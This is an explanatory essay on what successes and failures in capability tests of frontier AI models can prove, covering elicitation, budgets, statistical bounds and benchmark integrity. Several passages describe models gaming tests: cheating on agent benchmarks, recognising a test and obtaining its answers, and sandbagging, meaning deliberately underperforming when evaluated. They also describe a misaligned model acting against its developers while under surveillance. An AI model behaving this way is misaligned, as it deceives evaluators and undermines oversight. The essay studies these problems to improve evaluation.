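# What Successes and Failures Prove in Capability Tests of Frontier AI Models

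## Why a success and a failure in testing carry different weight

In a capability test, people give an AI model a task and score the result. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, chiefly the large language models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers and governments test them to judge whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and what safeguards they need. A success is stronger evidence than a failure because it shows that the model can do the task. A failure shows only that this attempt, with this much effort behind it, did not work, and a better attempt might have succeeded.

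### Dijkstra's argument about programs

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". The sentence is a corollary at the end of a section on the reliability of mechanisms, after an argument about a piece of hardware.

A computer at Dijkstra's university in Eindhoven had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. How could anyone be sure that it multiplied correctly? The naive answer is to try every case. Each factor can take 2^27 values, about 134 million, so there are 2^54 possible pairs, or roughly 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the whole set would take about 11,400 years, which agrees with Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000. (In a lecture from the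 same period, *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, Dijkstra gave over 30,000 years, which works out at about 53 microseconds each.)

The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life. Its users still needed all of them to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones it would have to do. Testers could check only a sample, and a sample might miss an entire class of critical cases.

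Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Someone who studies how it works inside may be able to argue that if certain cases come out right, "all others must work as well". For example, the lecture contains a line of program that replaces x by −x whenever x is negative. No one could run it on every number, but anyone can see from reading it that it treats all negative numbers in one way and leaves the rest alone, so two short arguments cover every case. These arguments assume that the computer can store −x for every negative x. Many computers can store one negative number whose positive counterpart is too large to store, and the line fails for that number. Dijkstra accepted the general point that a proof holds only where the machine has the properties the proof relies on.

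Taken literally, "never" is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists the exceptions. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, testers can try them all. Testing a 16-bit multiplier this way would take about a day at the speed of the Eindhoven machine. If users care only about a limited range, such as dates within 10,000 years of today, tests that cover that range can show that the function is correct there. And if testers can prove that a function that is right for one member of a class of inputs is right for every member, they need only one test per class.

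Whether every case can be tested also depends on computing power. A processor that checked a billion products a second would get through Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier in about seven months, but a 64-bit multiplier would take some 10^22 years. In each of these exceptions, the tester has either a complete list of the cases that matter or a proof that the untested cases behave like the tested ones, in addition to a string of passed tests.

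### From programs to models

One example is enough to prove that something exists. A single failed test therefore proves that a program has a bug. The same reasoning applies to models, except that a pass provides the proof, by showing that the model has an ability.

Dijkstra's remedy is hard to apply to a language model. An automatic training process adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of. No programmer wrote down the steps by which it answers a question, so there is no text to reason from. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that people do not understand AI systems well enough to guarantee safety. The exceptions do not help much either. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different messages of a hundred fragments each. Nearly all of them are gibberish,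 but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. Nor can anyone prove that a model which fails one hacking task will fail the next. Testers often have to use a proxy task, a safe or easier stand-in for the dangerous one, and assume that it is representative.

The choice of input matters because the same model performs very differently depending on how people use it. Elicitation is the work people do after a model's training to bring out its best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also build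 scaffolds, which are software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and stores notes, so that the model can work through a long task as an agent. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and in a test of weapons knowledge a refusal earns the same score as real ignorance. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds then available. Testers can go further and fine-tune the model, which means giving it more training on the task being tested.

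A better scaffold can greatly change a model's test result. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case involving CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Researchers at Google then built a new scaffold, Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The model's weights had not changed, so the 5% result had greatly understated what it could do.

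### What "can" and "cannot" mean

These cases suggest a definition with the conditions written into it. A model has the capability to do a task T, within a budget B and at a success rate p, if there exists some way of using it that costs no more than B and succeeds at rate p or better. If u stands for a way of using the model, cost(u) for what it takes and s(u) for how often it succeeds at T, then

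"can" means: there exists a u with cost(u) ≤ B and s(u) ≥ p;

"cannot" means: for every u with cost(u) ≤ B, s(u) < p.

A "way of using" the model covers the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and any further training. The budget covers time, money, skill, computation and access.

To establish "can", testers need to find one u that works. One lucky run does not establish a rate of 80%, which takes repeated runs. But where a user can recognise a success on seeing it, retrying until one comes is itself a way of using the model, and the failed tries count towards the budget. To establish "cannot", testers would have to cover every u within the budget, but in practice they try a handful, like the engineer in Eindhoven with a short list of multiplications. The people who later use the model will try far more u, and no one knows in advance which ones.

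The meaning of a claim that a model cannot do a task depends on the budget. If a model can do a task for ten dollars, it can also do it on any larger budget, because every way of using the model that costs less than ten dollars also costs less than a thousand. If it cannot do the task for a thousand dollars, it cannot do it for ten, but a failure at ten dollars leaves open whether it could succeed with a thousand. Without a stated budget, "this model cannot do the task" covers every possible expenditure, and no tester has evidence for a claim that broad.

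AISI has measured the effect of one part of the budget, the computation a model may use while it works. Testers count it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so "no model we tested can do this" was true at a limit of 10 million tokens but false as a general claim. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the best current models had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 2 hours when the limit was 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take a person about 14 hours.

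*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these findings, covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits ten to a thousand times the usual ones. The extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, where every model's score levelled off within its normal budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that such a plateau may not be a model's ceiling, because a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve. They present their own results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. In some runs the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, which raised scores considerably on certain benchmarks. A real attacker may or may not have this feedback, so it should count as part of the test's budget, along with money and time.

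A budget set in money buys more tokens each year as the price per token falls. A claim that a model cannot do a task for a thousand dollars can therefore become false even though the model has not changed.

People routinely drop these conditions when they report results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text papers on models with a switchable reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. They argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. For example, "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may mean that one small, cheap model failed with one prompt and no tools.

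### One model now, or models to come

Besides the budget, such a headline leaves out which model was tested. In AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, every model had failed, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A newer version then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. This did not refute the earlier result about what the early version could do within its budget, because the newer version had different weights. But anyone who had concluded from the failures that AI could not yet attack such systems had to abandon that conclusion when the newer version succeeded.

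People keep inventing scaffolds and prompts after a test is over, so the list of known ways to use a model grows even if its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

Nobody can test models that do not exist yet, so claims about them need a further premise. Developers commonly look for precursors, milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat their absence as grounds to continue. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. One underlying improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at once, and the test would then give no warning.

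### Where the analogy bends

A bug is a departure from what someone has specified a program should do. As the newsletter essay puts it, "You prove conformance to specification." A capability has no specification. Nobody designed GPT-4 Turbo to exploit a certain share of buffer overflows, so there is no document against which 5% or 71% would count as the right answer. Testers have to set the task, the success rate and the budget themselves, and different choices lead to different verdicts on the same model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observe in *Defining Model Capabilities* that the field had been measuring capabilities without examining what it means for a model to have one. The definition above settles the form of the claim, but leaves open whether, say, "gives serious help with a biological weapon" is precise enough to test.

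Training creates a different difficulty because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas running a program on a new input does not change the program. If a model fails a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning, the testers may have found an existing ability or added a new one. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that the answer depends on what counts as the system being tested. If it is the bare model, a prompt or scaffold is only another input, while fine-tuning produces a different agent. If it is the whole deployed system, a new scaffold produces a different system too.

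The budget is the better guide for judging risk. If the people of concern can fine-tune the model, then the capabilities they gain by doing so count. But the budget limit has to be explicit, because unlimited training could make almost any model capable, and the claim would no longer be about the original model in any useful sense.

A multiplier gives the same product whether or not an engineer is checking it, but a model may recognize from its input that it is being tested and could perform below its ability as a result, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester of models may therefore have to doubt the results of cases already tried, in addition to worrying, as Dijkstra did, about the untried ones.

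### Whether tests can give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that behavioural tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds, for two main reasons. First, there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best a model can do, so more fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting might always turn a failure into a success. Second, models can learn from what they read during a task, so one that narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous job might acquire the missing skill partway through. They consider this a limit of the whole approach of measuring capability by observed behaviour, which more thorough testing would not remove.

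Mahran describes the lower-bound view as a commonplace and proves one version of it. The proof relies on the fact that a model can ignore a distinction it is able to make, but cannot invent one it is unable to make. A person with full colour vision can answer a red-green test as a colour-blind person would, but a colour-blind person cannot reliably do the reverse. Similarly, a model that can distinguish everything its evaluator can, and more, can answer as if it distinguished only what the evaluator does. A model that cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can must answer both alike, and enough probing will reveal this. Passing therefore establishes the minimum a model can distinguish, not the maximum. It follows that no behavioural test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

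The proof shows that we cannot infer a model's inability from its behaviour without assuming that the model is cooperating. It covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which a task requires but does not guarantee success. It also assumes that the model can work out the imitation, and it does not estimate how likely any actual model is to try.

Others think testers can establish upper bounds if they specify what the bounds are relative to. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The testers stand in for people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds if the testers are at least as dangerous as those people. It holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, so testers must repeat the evaluation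 as techniques improve.

Another way to qualify the bound is to attach a probability to it. In a forum exchange entitled *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?*, a critic doubted that anyone could ever say a system is definitely incapable of something, regardless of what techniques people later devise. A respondent gave up that guarantee and defended forecasts instead, such as a forecast of what a model could do if a motivated actor spent $1 million improving it over four years. The model would be treated more strictly if the upper end of the forecast's 95% range crossed an agreed line. This argument relies on regularities in how agents improve with effort, which the respondent expected researchers to find, so it was partly a prediction about the field.

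Much of this dispute disappears once each claim states the budget it covers. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can support the claim that a model cannot do something under every possible way of using it. Redwood Research defends the narrower claim that a model cannot do it in the ways open to particular people in a particular setting. The two positions are compatible, and Barnett and Thiergart accept the narrower claim in principle. They write that tests could assess the risk of misuse for an existing model if evaluators could reliably outdo attackers at finding dangerous uses. They add that current evaluations very probably fall short of that, and that evaluators would lose their advantage if the weights were stolen or openly released. The remaining disagreement is about evidence and practice, and better practice could narrow it.

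The disagreement is hardest to resolve for models that might act on their own. In misuse, a person searches for ways to use the model, and testers can compare their own skill and money with that person's. A misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, would search for those ways itself, and it might be far better than any outsider at drawing on its own abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this case may be intractable. Redwood Research tries to address it by arguing either that the model is unlikely to sandbag or that fine-tuning would train the sandbagging away, but concedes in its post that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

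## What one successful test proves

A pass on a test shows that one model, with one prompt, set of tools and budget, once produced an output that the scoring system accepted. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability to do it. This is true if the model did complete the task, but a scoring system may also accept an answer that the model memorized, guessed or copied.

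### Passes that do not count

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, published guidelines for capability tests, including a section on avoiding overestimates. At the time, METR had not yet run a full evaluation under them and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

A model trained on the answer may repeat it without being able to work it out. METR advises developers to filter solutions out of the training data and, where that fails, to look for specific signs of memorisation in the run. These include a long verbatim passage from a known solution, a high score alongside poor reasoning, and a finished program written straight out on a task that normally takes rounds of debugging. An unusually high score is not enough by itself, because accepting it as proof would let testers explain away any result they disliked.

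OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified more directly. The benchmark is a set of 500 repairs to open-source software whose original fixes are public. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included both the parameter and the software release that introduced it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 then questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

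Repeating a question exposes most lucky guesses. A blind guess among ten options is right one time in ten, but three blind guesses in a row are all right only one time in a thousand. Testers have to reshuffle the options between attempts, since a model may favour one letter. For longer tasks, METR suggests looking for scores that swing widely between runs (its example is 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10) and for any success on very hard tasks.

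Scoring errors can fail correct solutions as well as pass incorrect ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, were broken. Most of the faults penalised correct solutions. False passes occur when a test checks too little of the requested feature and accepts an incomplete fix. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found this to be the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

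When testers suspect that a success came from a scoring error, METR would let them change the task and rerun it only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if people who retake it find it significantly easier than the original human testers did. The rule is strict because a developer who wants a low score on a dangerous task has a motive to dismiss successes as spurious.

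Shortcuts are harder to catch, because the scoring system may work exactly as designed. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some models had looked up the answers online, and others had exploited a gap in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the records from an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, the model succeeded by cheating. It crashed the target server instead of using the intended flaw. The share was 0.3% or less on the other two benchmarks.

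These rates are low partly because the models found few easy shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents had exploited them. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

The usual way to check whether a model passed by using a shortcut is to read the transcript, the log of what the model did. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* now requires a transcript for every passing run and gives shortcut solutions a score of zero. But a suspicious step in a transcript may have had no effect on the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore check that the test exposed a shortcut, that the model used it, and that the result earned credit. Where possible, they compare the score with one obtained on the same task without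 the shortcut. The difference is the shortcut's contribution.

Reading transcripts after a test can also miss exploits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite evidence that automated detectors are unreliable and argue that designers should attack their own benchmarks before release. Their auditing system reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

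Some shortcuts are abilities in their own right. Crashing a server does not show that a model can exploit a particular flaw, but it would be enough for an attacker who only wants the server offline. Such a pass counts only if the same shortcut would be available in the real case. Copying from an answer key does not count, because the key exists only in the test.

The tester can also cause the success by putting a hint in the prompt, rescuing a stalled run or tuning a scaffold on the same tasks used for the final score. METR's guidelines let testers fix certain trivial failures and even count the run as a success. As a safeguard, METR has testers tune the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another. A much higher score on the first set suggests that the scaffold is overfitted to those tasks. An outside reviewer can also read the transcripts of the scored runs. OpenAI faced the same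 problem in its memorisation check, because GPT-5 could see the answers while it questioned the other models. OpenAI had another model confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

A hint does not invalidate a success if the people the test is concerned with could have given the same hint. A success that depended on a virologist's hint shows what the model can do for a virologist.

### A corrected score

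BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that a model can answer only by searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally reported that the model, working as a single agent, answered 946 correctly, a score of 74.72%. In March 2026 a better detection pipeline flagged nine of these answers as unintended solutions that the first pipeline had missed. Anthropic marked all nine wrong without running them again, which lowered the score to 937 correct answers, or 74.01%.

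In a second setup, one agent divided the work among several others. The new pipeline flagged 11 answers, and this time Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model got five of the 11 right without the leak, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic made the same correction for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which still answered eight of its 11 flagged questions correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in one case this model had recognised the test and obtained the answers.

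Across the two models, Anthropic got correct answers on 13 of the 22 questions it reran. A disqualified pass is not evidence for or against the model's having an ability, and only a clean run can settle whether the model has it. By marking the nine single-agent answers wrong, Anthropic probably understated what the model could do on those questions.

Nine answers out of 1,266 barely change the average. The distortion is far greater when a claim rests on a few long tasks, as in METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and over 270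 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

### Once in several attempts, or every time

Even a clean pass is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, and testers can easily get one by running many attempts and reporting the best.

Researchers separate two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

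pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. Over three attempts, it has a 97.3% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

Testers do not know p, so they have to estimate both measures from the runs they have. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) does this by counting subsets. Suppose 7 of 10 runs succeeded. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, 119 include at least one success and 35 consist only of successes, which gives estimates of 99.2% and 29.2%. These differ from the figures for a known 70% rate because ten runs are a small sample.

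In practice, models often succeed at a task once without being able to do it reliably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and all 20 times on 47.53% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.50% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about one task in 3,500. It must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. An average score is thus a poor guide to how reliable a model is on a particular task.

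The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and whether the user can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can run a model a thousand times, and a working exploit is obvious when it appears, so the relevant measure is pass@k, with k as large as the attacker's budget allows. A novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not learn for weeks that a step was wrong, and could not pick the one correct answer out of twenty. Reliability matters more there. It also matters for a model acting against its developers under surveillance, because the first failed attempt might expose it.

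Success in a long operation can depend on both how reliably a model completes each step and whether it can retry the steps it fails. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, would finish a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's The Last Ones, in 19% of attempts. If failures are visible and harmless, so that the model can try each step twice, it would finish in 92% of attempts.

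An unreliable ability may also improve with training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and does not limit what the model could do after more training. Developers use such training to make a model's occasional successes more frequent.

### From the test task to real harm

If a model reliably answers most of a set of biology questions correctly and without shortcuts, the test proves that it can answer questions of that kind. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the score predicts its performance on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from a test set.

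Even the format of a question can change the result. On Anthropic's structural biology test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85.3% when choosing from a list of answers and 24.7% when producing its own. The list contained many wrong options, so blind guessing cannot explain the higher score. The model could probably recognise many answers it could not produce, and someone planning an attack does not have a list to choose from.

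In software, researchers can safely compare the proxy with the real task. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, because of poor style, damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem.

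The passes proved that the models could satisfy the automated tests. The failures to meet the maintainers' standard are only weak evidence that the models couldn't meet it, because they had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting might remove many of the faults, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

Nobody can run the equivalent comparison for biological weapons, and more steps separate a successful test from a working weapon. A person would have to ask the right questions, notice the model's mistakes, obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work. A question-and-answer test measures none of this. An uplift trial, which compares people with and without a model's help, measures more of it, but still on a safe substitute task.

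Developers still have to estimate harm from test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below earlier models on Anthropic's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic inferred that the model would probably give a biological attacker no more help than Claude Opus 4.6 would. That inference assumes that test scores and real assistance rise and fall together, as does inferring danger from a high score. The assumption can be wrong in either direction. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model may do considerably better in real use than in a controlled test, because the test was too narrow a proxy or because users find approaches that the testers did not try.

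A high score shows only that the model can answer the test's questions. A developer can still have good reason to tighten safeguards, since waiting for direct proof could mean waiting for an attack, but that decision rests on a judgment about how the model's answers could help someone build a weapon.

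## What repeated failures prove, and with what probability

A single failure shows very little, but failures add up, and a short calculation gives the worth of a long run of them.

### The upper limit after a run of failures

Suppose a model has an unknown chance p of succeeding at each attempt, and it fails all n attempts that testers make. If the attempts are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. A high success rate would make a long run of failures very unlikely, so the run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, testers reject every value of p that would have produced the run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

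p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures this is 1 − 0.9705, or 2.95%. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The 95% attached to this limit means that testers who used the method many times would set a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's success rate is under 2.95% also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

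Success rates far below a limit of 3% matter once many people use a model. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of failing every attempt in a 100-attempt test. If its users make 10,000 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
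| 10 | 25.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

After 100 failed attempts by testers, an attacker who makes only 100 more could still have a high chance of success. The failures leave open, at 95% confidence, a success rate of up to 2.95% per attempt. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success, though the attacker would need to be able to recognise it.

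*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition on five openly available models, using 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The experiment measured willingness more than skill, but the arithmetic of repetition is the same for both. An automatic judge scored the answers, and a judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

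### What the formula assumes

The formula applies only if the set-up stays the same. If testers rewrite the prompt halfway through 100 failed attempts, they have two runs of 50 failures, each with its own underlying success rate, and the upper limit on each rate is about 6%.

It also requires independent attempts. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the repeats add no information. The testers then have ten independent failures rather than 100, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can do is 26%. With real models, repeats add some information but less than independent attempts would, as happened on the repeated office tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues.

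Finally, the tasks must be a random sample of those that matter. Testers tend to pick tasks that are safe, short and easy to score, and a limit derived from these applies only to similar tasks.

Even when all three conditions hold, the limit applies only to the set-up tested, which is one of many that a budget allows. Thousands more runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its first scaffold on CyberSecEval 2 would have made the 5% estimate more precise but would not have revealed that a new scaffold could reach 71%. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. How much untried set-ups usually add is an empirical question, and testers try to allow for it with a safety margin.

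### How much a failed test should change an estimate

Testers usually want to know how likely it is that the model has the capability, given that they did not find it. Bayes' theorem answers this if they can supply two numbers. One is the prior, π, the probability they gave to the capability before testing. The other is the detection probability, d, the chance that their testing would have found the capability if the model had it. Assume that a model without the capability never passes. Then, after a failed test,

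P(capability) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

If 30 of 100 models have a capability, the prior probability that any one of them has it is 30%. Testing that detects the capability 80% of the time finds it in 24 of the 30 models and misses it in 6. The 70 models without it also fail, so 6 of the 76 failing models, about 8%, have the capability. If the testing detects it only 30% of the time, it finds 9 and misses 21, so 21 of the 91 failing models, about 23%, have it, although a failing model's test report would look identical in both cases.

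The prior matters too. If testers thought a model was 70% likely to have the capability, perhaps because its predecessor came close, failing a test that detects the capability 80% of the time still leaves a 32% chance that the model has it.

More attempts with the same set-up soon stop helping. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the testers' set-up can bring out the capability. With enough attempts, they will almost certainly see a success if the set-up works, but no number of attempts can raise the detection probability above 30% or reduce the example's estimate to less than 23%. If a second team uses a different set-up with its own 30% chance, independent of the first team's, the combined detection probability rises to 51% and the estimate falls to 17%. Two teams that use the same scaffold and the same prompting habits gain much less.

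### Where a detection probability could come from

When a model fails a test, the result gives almost no information about how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it, so testers need other evidence. They can hide known abilities in models and count how many a testing team finds. They can also check how often earlier tests had caught abilities that came to light after release.

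A perfect record supports less confidence than it may seem to. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered how far to trust a method of building software that had worked every time so far. If it has worked n times, and one starts with no view about its success rate, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a testing team that has found five hidden abilities out of five would have a 6/7 (86%) chance of finding the next. If the prior probability that a model has a hidden ability is 30%, that team's failure to find it would lower the probability to about 6%.

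Littlewood and Strigini warn that the rule works only if the new case resembles the old ones, and that nobody had a convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. The same problem arises with AI models, because a record built on weaker models may not apply to a model that needs a more elaborate scaffold or deliberately underperforms.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They place all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and give each level u a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the available tests detect that level in an AI system that has reached it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the system has reached level y, the chance that testers fail to notice that it has passed a threshold y* is

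exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a threshold at level 5 and a system at level 10, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. It is this low because a system well past the threshold can trigger many tests. Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 40%. When they moved the threshold into this thinly tested range, the chance rose above 80%, and quadrupling the sensitivity at the lower levels did not solve the problem.

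These numbers are illustrations, and the model assumes there are no false alarms. In practice, testers need sensitive tests above a danger threshold as well as just below it. Bova and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to work out r(u) from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests frontier models, because evaluators combine several sets of tests, false alarms do occur, and the rate of missed abilities may change as systems improve. Evaluators report pass rates, sometimes with standard errors, but these do not show how often the same procedure would miss an ability that was present. Bova and colleagues call for separate experiments to calibrate each test and leave a matching model of upper bounds to future work.

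Without such experiments, a detection probability is an expert's guess. It is still worth writing down, because a developer who says that a failed test makes a capability unlikely has assumed some value for it, and others can challenge that assumption more easily if the developer states a number, such as 80%.

### The same arithmetic in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The same formulas apply to capability tests, although the rare event is a success by the model rather than a failure of the program.

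*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examines a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

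Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with a particular form of complete ignorance about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. By the same calculation, a model that has failed 1,000 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000, and a 91% chance in the next 10,000. The even chance is lower than the 95% calculated earlier for an equal number of new attempts because it averages over all possible success rates, while the 95% assumes the highest rate that the test does not rule out.

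An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with strong evidence from elsewhere. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants a system to have a median life of a million hours, and can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe it has that life before the test begins, so the test adds almost nothing. Similarly, if a developer claims that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success at some task and has made only a few hundred attempts, nearly all the support for the claim must come from something other than those attempts.

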